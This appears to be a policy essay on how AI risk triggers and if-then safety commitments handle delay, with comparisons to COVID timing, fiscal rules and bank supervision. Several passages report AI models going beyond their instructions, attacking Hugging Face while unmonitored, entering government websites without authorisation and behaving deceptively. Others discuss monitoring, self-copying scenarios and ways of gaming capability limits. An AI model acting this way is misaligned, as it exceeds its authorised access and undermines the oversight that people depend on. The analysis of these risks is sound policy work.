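A 32-fold increase in time horizon does not make a model 32 times as dangerous, and may not even make it 32 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks took people with how hard they were for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people between about two and thirty minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI capability has the kind of true unit that temperature has. A test can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better.

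METR's original tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But models are improving at this too. One reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

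Results from everyday work differ even more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. If that gap stayed constant, it would not affect the delay formula. But Naam also found that this task length grew much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than the extrapolations predict, which would mean a longer doubling time for ordinary work.

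Danger also depends on which ability improves. A model that can carry out nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack may barely help an unskilled attacker, but a small improvement that adds the tenth could make it very dangerous. A much larger improvement in writing ordinary software might add almost nothing to the risk. Access and defences matter as well. If defenders always got the best model first, as some did with Mythos 5, better hacking ability could reduce the risk for a while.

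The formula is therefore more useful for judging how outdated a response will be than for judging how much harm the delay will cause. In the hypothetical case, engineers might design a containment standard for models that can do week-long tasks. By the time the standard became compulsory, it would have to contain models that can do far longer tasks, and nobody would have tested it on those models.

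### One week in March 2020

The harm from delay is easier to estimate for an epidemic than for AI, because the number of infected people doubles and the harm grows with it. Pei, Kandula and Shaman estimated what would have happened if the United States had introduced its first COVID-19 control measures one or two weeks earlier in 2020. They modelled how the virus spread within and between 3,142 counties, and fitted the model to reported cases, deaths and data on people's movements. They then shifted the changes in transmission that began on 15 March to an earlier date and reran the model up to 3 May.

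Acting one week earlier would have prevented about 35,000 deaths, or 54 percent of the national total by that date. In the New York metropolitan area, the centre of the American epidemic at the time, it would have prevented 86 percent. The week's delay therefore roughly doubled deaths nationally and multiplied them by seven in New York. Acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 89 percent of deaths nationally, although a Johns Hopkins review quotes the figure as 83 percent.

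The main assumption is that the same measures would have worked as well a week or two earlier. In that review, *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, NCRC doubts this because people might have been less willing to stay at home when the threat seemed smaller. The model also attributes every change in behaviour, including changes that people made on their own, to official measures. Some people probably stayed at home because they had seen the death toll rise, and they would not have had that reason if the order had come earlier. Both problems suggest that the study overstates the benefit of acting sooner.

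A similar study of England, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found that acting one week earlier would have reduced confirmed cases by 74 percent by 1 June 2020 and prevented about 34,000 deaths. A 74 percent reduction from a single week implies that cases were doubling about every 3.6 days. METR's latest doubling time for AI is 3.6 months, so a seven-month delay in responding allows about as much growth as a one-week delay did in England.

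*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* reports that the date of an order had only a modest overall effect on how long cases and deaths took to peak, though the effect was fairly strong in places that acted late. This does not directly conflict with findings that timing had a larger effect on the number of deaths, because the time to the peak is a different outcome.

Pei, Kandula and Shaman also simulated counties relaxing their measures in May and infections beginning to rise again. Confirmed cases would keep falling for almost two weeks, because people are infected some time before a test confirms it, and officials watching the case count would think the policy was working. Each further week they waited to tighten the measures again would add about 32,000 deaths by July. Counts of AI incidents could mislead officials in the same way, since companies may take weeks to discover an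 incident and longer to report it.

### When waiting is the better choice

A government need not act on every warning. A simple rule is to act now if p × D is greater than C, where p is the probability that the warning is right, D is the extra loss from waiting if it is right, and C is the cost of acting now.

Suppose p is 0.1 and D is 50, with losses and costs measured in the same unit. The expected loss from waiting is then 5, which justifies a reversible measure that costs 2, such as suspending access to a model for a few weeks. An irreversible measure that costs 20 would be justified only if p rose above 0.4.

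D is the extra harm that waiting would cause, not the total harm the hazard could do. If a disaster would do 200 units of harm after a prompt response and 250 after a late one, D is 50, because the other 200 would happen either way. D also depends on how long the government would wait. If officials had delayed the Fable 5 order by a day to test other models, D would have been whatever extra harm attackers could have done in that day.

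A government that has prepared its response can also justify waiting longer for evidence. If preparation shortens a later response from years to weeks, D might fall from 50 to 10. The expected loss from waiting would then be only 1, so even the measure that costs 2 would no longer be worth taking at once.

The rule is least helpful for the most extreme risks. If D is 50,000, a probability of one in ten thousand gives the same expected loss of 5. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small for a new kind of AI hazard, so the answer depends almost entirely on a guess. The rule also treats the decision as a single choice between acting and waiting, although a government can often learn more and then choose again.

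### Option value

Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open while learning. Suppose again that a warning has a 10 percent chance of being right and that a three-month test will show whether it is. If the warning is right and the government never acts, the loss will be 100. A permanent measure costs 20 and prevents the whole loss if the government takes it now, but only half if the government waits for the test. A temporary measure costs 2 and prevents any harm while the test runs.

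| Choice | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent measure now | 20 | 20 |
| Never act | 0.1 × 100 | 10 |
| Wait for the test, then take the permanent measure if needed | 0.1 × (20 + 50) | 7 |
| Temporary measure now, permanent measure after the test if needed | 2 + 0.1 × 20 | 4 |

Without the temporary measure, the government does best to wait. Its expected loss is then 7, compared with 10 if it had to make a final decision today, so the option to wait is worth 3. If the temporary measure is available, the government does better to adopt it immediately, because that keeps both choices open until the result arrives.

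Option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open, can favour either waiting or acting early, depending on which mistake the government can undo. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, publication can't be reversed, but a government that postpones it for a month can still allow it later. Closing a laboratory and dispersing its staff is harder to reverse, so there is more reason to wait for evidence before doing that.

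Waiting is also worthwhile only if useful information arrives before the harm does. The epidemic-modelling paper *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that holding a measure in reserve while learning about a disease is sometimes best. In a fast-growing epidemic, however, there is effectively no time to learn until strong measures have slowed transmission. AI may leave somewhat more time. A METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and at the latest doubling time the horizon grows by about 9 percent in two weeks. A government can usually wait that long, though not the eighteen months in the earlier example. But tests may become less informative as models improve. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks then could not reliably measure horizons above sixteen hours, and in the November update most of the human completion times for the new tasks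 were estimates.

The case for a temporary measure also assumes that the government will lift it if the warning proves wrong. Suppose an unnecessary temporary measure might become permanent, as much of the PATRIOT Act did, and cost 20 instead of 2. If the chance of that is above about 19 percent, the government in the example would do better to wait for the test.

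## What must a rule say if it is to work when the warning comes?

A complete if-then rule has seven parts: something to measure, a threshold, someone who declares the threshold crossed, an action, legal authority for the action, the resources to carry it out, and a condition for ending the action. Setting the ending condition in advance helps keep a temporary measure from becoming permanent.

### A complete example

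In the earlier example, a government institute tests whether models can break into a simulated company network. Its experts believe that a model that succeeds at least half the time would make serious attacks on real companies much easier. The government turns the test into the following rule.

| Part | In the example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Break-ins in ten attempts at the institute, with the model's safeguards switched off | The developer and the institute run different tests and argue about which one counts |
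| Threshold | Five successes | Four successes alarm some officials and reassure others |
| Declaration | The institute's director decides within three working days | The institute waits for the minister, who waits for the security services |
| Action | The developer limits the model to vetted security teams within 48 hours | Officials agree that the model is dangerous and spend weeks choosing a response |
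| Authority | A law already lets the minister order such limits | The developer refuses, or a court suspends the order |
| Resources | The institute has testers, computing power and a list of vetted teams | Nobody can run the test, or defenders lose access along with everyone else |
| Ending | The order lapses after 60 days unless a new test supports renewing it | The limits stay because no official wants the blame for lifting them |

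The Fable 5 order specified an action and had legal authority, but it had no published measure, threshold or ending condition, so the Commerce Department later had to work out with Anthropic what would end the controls.

### Karnofsky's tripwire

AI companies published the first policies of this kind in late 2023. Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, explained it to a wider audience in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The basic promise is that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay it until certain safeguards are in place.

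In Karnofsky's main example, a model reaches the "tripwire" if its advice would give a malicious novice a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and must store its weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

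People who disagree about whether the capability will arrive soon, or at all, can accept the same tripwire. Those who expect it next year will expect the rule to bring strong safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive will expect the rule to require little more than testing.

Karnofsky also describes the limits of if-then commitments. They are better suited to sudden disasters that safeguards can prevent than to harms that build up through many small incidents. They may miss risks that nobody has thought of, although some safeguards, such as strong security for model weights, would help against many dangers. Voluntary commitments will probably not hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, so Karnofsky expects regulation to be necessary.

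Careful developers may also fall behind careless ones. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause letting a developer stop complying if a rival outside the scheme was close to building a more capable model. This would protect careful developers, but a single developer outside the scheme could then release all the others from their commitments.

### Thresholds that are hard to measure

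The most direct test of Karnofsky's tripwire would be to give novices a model and basic equipment, ask them to make a weapon, and compare their success with a control group's. Nobody can run this experiment, because it would produce weapons. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties but use a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model, to learn which steps advice helps with most.

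Both methods are slow and expensive, so in 2024 most evaluators used question sets that were much easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test probably can't do the harder task, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Such tests therefore become less useful as models approach the tripwire. Evaluators can also underestimate a model by prompting it badly, or overestimate it because it has memorised similar problems.

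Even a test that measures the right thing can give the wrong result by chance. In the example, the government wants to catch models that would succeed at least half the time over many attempts. The next table shows how often different versions of the test would misclassify two models, one with a success rate well below half and one with a rate above half.

| Threshold | Model with a true success rate of 40% sets off the rule | Model with a true success rate of 60% escapes it |
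|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 attempts | 37% | 17% |
| 3 of 10 attempts | 83% | 1% |
| 50 of 100 attempts | 3% | 2% |

Lowering the threshold to three gives the government a safety margin, which Karnofsky recommends. It also produces many more false alarms. Running more attempts reduces both kinds of error but takes more time and computing power, which is one reason to arrange the resources in advance.

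### The argument over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure that all developers could use. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues for this measure, which describes how well a model predicts text. As a model reads a passage, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions give lower scores on both measures. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a perplexity of 2 and, using natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.69.

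*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) describes a proposal for developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. It reports that on OpenAI's own test text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and recent models below 0.8. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

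They may not have long to agree. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's score has fallen by about 0.156 per year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 per year before then. A drop from 0.8 to 0.7 would take less than eight months at the new rate, compared with about four and a half years at the old one.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They suggested that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what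 would follow a breach. The proposal has a measure, an action and a partial ending condition, but lacks most of the other parts.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One is that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Kaplan's evidence comes from OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. The figures below are from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

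| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period, though it might work better now that pretraining is improving quickly again. Pachocki had acknowledged the problem and proposed combining perplexity with other measurements.

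Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, and it would pass any limit.

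An auditor would easily notice that trick, but subtler versions would be harder to catch. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model extra training to bring out abilities the company has hidden. Some cases would still be unclear, because a company might have a legitimate reason for a change that worsens its score. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, address the same problem for limits on computing power. They want definitions that still work when companies relabel what they do, and would rather restrict some harmless work than leave dangerous work unrestricted.

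Even honest scores from two companies may not be comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. Anthropic would therefore reach a limit on loss per token sooner. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to correct, and Larsen and colleagues agree that a third party could create a shared test.

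The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models unintended aims. Kaplan would also track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they can disagree, so a rule would have to state in advance whether one bad result is enough to trigger a response.

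Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would help, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. They worry more that lifting the limit could release several months of progress at once, if companies had kept discovering better training methods they weren't allowed to use. It might therefore be better to relax the limit in steps. Lifting it also requires evidence that going further is safe, and the AI policy commentator Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, doubted that anyone would soon know how to get that evidence.

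Some rules don't use capability thresholds. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. This rule has no test score to manipulate, but it requires the same wait for harmless and dangerous models.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg used climate-themed laboratory games, published in 2012 and 2014, to test how uncertainty about a danger point affects cooperation. Each group had ten players, and each player had ten chips worth €0.10 and ten worth €1. Every chip a player put into a common pool paid each player €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15.

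In one version, the players knew the threshold was 150 chips. They could reach it if each player gave fifteen, at a cost of €6 per player. If everyone else did so, a player who kept back a €1 chip would save €1 and lose €15, so cheating made no sense.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200. Within that range, each extra chip reduced the chance of disaster by about one percentage point. Giving a chip that might cost €1 was worth only 20 cents to the player, 15 cents from the lower risk and 5 cents from the payment, but it was worth €2 to the group. The group therefore did best if everyone gave everything, but each player did better by keeping the expensive chips.

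The players behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, but in groups that didn't know it, cooperation collapsed and disaster became almost certain. In the 2014 experiment, cooperation often survived if the uncertainty was small enough. With these payoffs, a player gains by keeping back a €1 chip unless the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips.

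Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies this research to AI and writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of the threshold are uncertain. The 2012 experiment supports this claim only for location. When players knew the threshold but not how large the loss would be, they cooperated about as well as when they knew both.

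This suggests that developers would find it easier to cooperate around a definite limit, even a somewhat arbitrary one. But the players were risking small sums and had no rivals to beat. Also, crossing an agreed limit, unlike crossing a real danger point, may do a company no immediate harm. In the game, players automatically lost €15 if they crossed the known threshold. Someone would have to impose a penalty for crossing a perplexity limit, and Altman and Brockman named neither the penalty nor who would impose it.

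### Filing responses in advance

Mengesha thinks companies and governments are also uncertain about each other. AI companies' safety policies describe what each will do about its own models, but hardly cover what happens if prevention fails and several organisations must respond together. For example, existing policies have no explicit trigger for a model that copies itself to an outside server but fails to improve itself further.

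Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel with changing members would write a set of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and might find that a cloud company intended to wait for a government order while the government expected the company to act on its own.

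The public could see the scenarios, but the plans might remain confidential. Organisations with good plans could get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or a better chance at government contracts. They might also have to put up a bond, which they would lose if their trigger was met and they did nothing.

The registry does more than Karnofsky's paper to show each organisation what the others intend. However, the three items in each plan leave out who declares the trigger met, what legal authority the organisation has and when its response ends. The first omission is serious because an organisation about to lose its bond money will dispute whether its trigger was met. Mengesha lists other ways the registry could fail: the scenarios could be badly chosen, companies could file impressive plans they are unable or unwilling to carry out, and everyone could mistake a filed plan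 for real preparation. A basic version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, so a government could try it cheaply before deciding on bonds or legal duties.

### Triggers that people might have written in 2020

Some people who want to pause AI development argue that the triggers have already been met. They reason that an if-then commitment written in 2020 might have called for a pause once a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done both, at least in tests. They conclude that developers should act as if they had made the commitment, and pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the developers have put them in place. They think a pause is justified even though some of the evidence is ambiguous, because it is meant for models that look potentially dangerous.

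The argument is right that when expectations are unwritten, people can get used to each new warning sign and raise their threshold for alarm without noticing. But anyone who writes a 2020 rule today already knows what models went on to do, and can choose triggers that those models have met. Researchers have also learned more since 2020, so an experiment that provokes deception in an artificial setting may be weaker evidence of danger than it would have seemed then. It may instead be just as strong, and seem weaker only because it is familiar.

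The imagined commitment is also incomplete because it does not specify who would judge whether a model's behaviour counts as deception. The pause would end only when researchers agree, and they disagree about many other things. If all of them must agree, a few holdouts could prolong it indefinitely, and if a majority is enough, someone has to decide who gets a vote.

A government can avoid some of this dispute by publishing its triggers with a date, but it should still be able to correct a bad trigger. In the simulated network example, the institute could be allowed to change the threshold of five successes if it published its reasons, but not after it had begun testing a model to which the new threshold would apply.

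## Are advance commitments kept once the trigger is met?

Publishing a trigger in advance only helps if somebody acts when it is met. In the best-documented cases, Congress mostly avoided the limits it had set for itself, while payments from money set aside beforehand went out as promised. AI companies have kept some of their commitments but loosened several as their models approached the thresholds.

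### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of houses on a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, but once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them with dams. People who expect this build there anyway.

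Suppose the houses are worth 10 units to their owners, a dam costs taxpayers 30, and a flood without a dam does 50 in damage.

| Outcome | Calculation | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 |
| Houses and a dam | 10 − 30 | −20 |
| Houses and no dam | 10 − 50 | −40 |

If the houses are already there, the government does better to build the dam. A promise never to build one would produce the best outcome only if people believed it, and they have good reason to doubt it.

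In the paper's two-period model, people make a first decision, x₁, which depends partly on the policy, π₂, that they expect the government to choose later. A government that waits and then picks the best π₂ treats x₁ as fixed. The best advance plan takes account of one more term:

∂X₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂x₁)

Here S is social welfare, x₂ is people's second decision, and X₁ and X₂ describe how people's decisions respond to policy and to each other. The term is the effect of the expected policy on the first decision, multiplied by the effect of that decision on welfare. In the flood-plain example, it is the benefit of discouraging people from building. Waiting gives the best result only if the term is zero.

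Friedman's case for fixed rules depended on officials not knowing when their policies would take effect or how strongly. Kydland and Prescott's case holds even if officials know both. Their case doesn't depend on conflicting interests either. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem they describe arises even in a society of identical households.

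A government that promises to halt dangerous models faces a similar problem. The promise gives developers a reason to build safeguards early. But if a developer reaches the threshold without them, a halt will hurt its customers, staff and investors, and the government may prefer to grant more time. Developers who expect an extension have less reason to prepare. A company's own promise can be time-inconsistent too. It may persuade legislators to delay legislation or researchers to join the company, and the company keeps some of those benefits even if it later breaks the promise.

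Changing a commitment because of new evidence can be sensible, and is different from dropping it because it has become burdensome. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which has happened.

### Congress and its own budget rules

Congress passed a law in 2003 that set a financial trigger for Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Medicare's trustees must estimate each year whether general tax revenue will soon cover more than 45 percent of the programme's spending. If they find that it will two years in a row, they issue a "funding warning". The president must then propose legislation, and Congress must consider it under a faster procedure.

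The trustees issued the first warning in 2007, and President Bush sent Congress a proposal in February 2008. That July, the House voted to suspend the fast procedure for the rest of the session. The trustees issued a warning every year until 2013 and resumed in 2018, but no warning through 2025 led Congress to pass the legislation the trigger was supposed to produce. The Obama administration treated the president's duty to propose a bill as advisory.

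Nobody seriously disputed that the Medicare trustees' estimates had crossed the threshold, but many members of Congress questioned whether the threshold meant anything, because Medicare relies on general revenue by design. The trigger also required only a proposal and a debate, so ignoring it had no immediate consequence.

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set a limit on the US federal deficit that fell each year. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit by more than a small margin, automatic cuts would apply to most programmes outside a protected list that included Social Security. The first cuts, of $11.7 billion, took effect in March 1986. In July the Supreme Court ruled that the official who determined the cuts could not do so, because Congress had the power to remove him. Congress gave the job to the White House budget office in 1987 and raised the deficit limits at the same time.

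| Fiscal year | Original limit ($ billion) | Revised limit ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The deficit exceeded the limit every year. Because the cuts depended on forecasts, officials could avoid them with optimistic assumptions or accounting tricks, such as moving a military payday into a different fiscal year. In the autumn of 1990, a weakening economy and the cost of rescuing failed savings banks raised the forecast deficit so much that the law required more than $80 billion in cuts, but Congress replaced the limits instead.

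The threat did help push both parties into a large deficit-reduction deal that year. The new law capped the spending that Congress approves annually and required Congress to pay for tax cuts and new benefits. Congress kept to these rules fairly well for most of the 1990s, perhaps because they covered its own decisions rather than the deficit, which also depends on the economy.

### Closing weak banks

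Bank supervision has a similar problem, which Money and Banking's primer *Time Consistency* uses as one of its three main examples. Supervisors want banks to believe that they will close a failing bank promptly, but when one gets into trouble, supervisors are tempted to wait and hope it recovers. In the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open. Some took bigger risks to win back their losses, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

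Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which took effect a year later. It sorts banks into five categories by how much capital they have to absorb losses. A bank that falls into the third category must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its tangible equity drops to 2 percent of its assets, the regulator normally has 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship. Regulators can choose another course if they document why it would be better and the agency that insures deposits agrees.

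The economists Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks had increased their capital in response without taking on more credit risk, as Kydland and Prescott would predict if banks believed the threat. The results were worse in the 2008 financial crisis. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that every bank that failed after going through the process for lack of capital had cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' size, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through it.

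Regulators had mostly followed the rule, but the trigger came too late. Capital falls only after a bank records its losses, which can be long after the bad loans. Silicon Valley Bank was still in the top capital category when it collapsed in March 2023.

### Pandemic bonds and flood forecasts

The World Bank issued pandemic bonds in 2017 to provide money quickly to poor countries during an outbreak. Investors put up $320 million in return for high interest, and would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met the conditions in the contract. Related contracts added $105 million. The scheme could pay at most about $196 million for a coronavirus outbreak.

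COVID-19 met the conditions for payment on 31 March 2020. These required at least twelve weeks since the outbreak began, at least twenty deaths in a second country, and evidence that cases were still growing. By then more than 36,000 people had died worldwide. An outside modelling firm confirmed in mid-April that the conditions had been met, and the full amount went to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

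The investors could not refuse to pay, since the World Bank already held their money. But the bonds' conditions delayed the payment until the pandemic was well under way. The conditions also excluded an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020, because too few people died in any other country. A separate cash fund in the same facility had looser conditions and did pay for the Ebola response. The World Bank did not issue a second round of bonds.

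A United Nations emergency fund kept its commitment in Bangladesh. It had agreed in advance which forecasts would trigger funding, how much it would release, and to which agencies. On 4 July 2020, a forecast showed a high chance of severe flooding on the Jamuna river within ten days, and the fund released $5.2 million the same day. A shorter-range forecast confirmed the danger a week later. The World Food Programme then sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of some 23,000 households before the flood peaked.

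Ashley Pople and colleagues compared households that received the money with similar ones that did not. Recipients were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better and had lost fewer assets. The researchers did not assign the payments at random, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

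OpenAI published the first version of its safety rules in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general instruction. If a model reached this level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard, but expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

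| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its next model, Astra |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
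| 3 September | Began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra, starting with selected organisations |

In its August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and some training and testing continued. On a strict reading, the framework required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra until the company had a Critical standard. On a looser reading, OpenAI had to halt only once Astra was formally rated on 1 September, and by then it had put new safeguards in place.

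OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the rating and the clearance together, so the formal rating did not delay the release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the provisional finding in August had already slowed it. OpenAI supported the clearance with its own tests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and doesn't specify how often a model must refuse, so outsiders could not check whether 91.5 percent was enough.

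OpenAI also accepted higher computing costs. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimated that new monitoring would add roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covers. If the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The model that attacked Hugging Face in July was unmonitored because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

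OpenAI was revising the framework to cover training as well as release, and the July attack supports the need for this. But the company had expected to finish the revision before a model became Critical. On 28 September, almost four weeks after the rating, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for its new training practices as work in progress. It was also unclear who had been applying the existing framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

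### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI had already changed its commitments in 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework's tracked dangers, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this argument unconvincing.

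Mengesha notes that Anthropic later added a similar clause about rivals to its policy. Under its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025 Anthropic was among the developers that took the precaution of adding safeguards to a new model, as its policy required. About a week earlier, however, it had narrowed the security standard for models at that level to cover fewer insider threats.

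In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with published safety goals and regular risk reports. It explained that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had not brought in the rules it had hoped for, and that one company alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It said it would still consider a delay if it was ahead of other developers and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

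Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025 to make clear that its safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that one company's safeguards do little to protect society if other developers have none. That is a fair point about risks that any developer can cause, but a promise with this condition is weakest when competition is most intense, which is probably when the thresholds will matter most.

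The companies have sometimes acted differently despite this pressure. In August, OpenAI paused some work days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It was more persistent than earlier models at finishing tasks, but also more likely to go beyond its instructions. It was also more prone to deception (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

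The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases entering government websites without authorisation. It promised not to resume until it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

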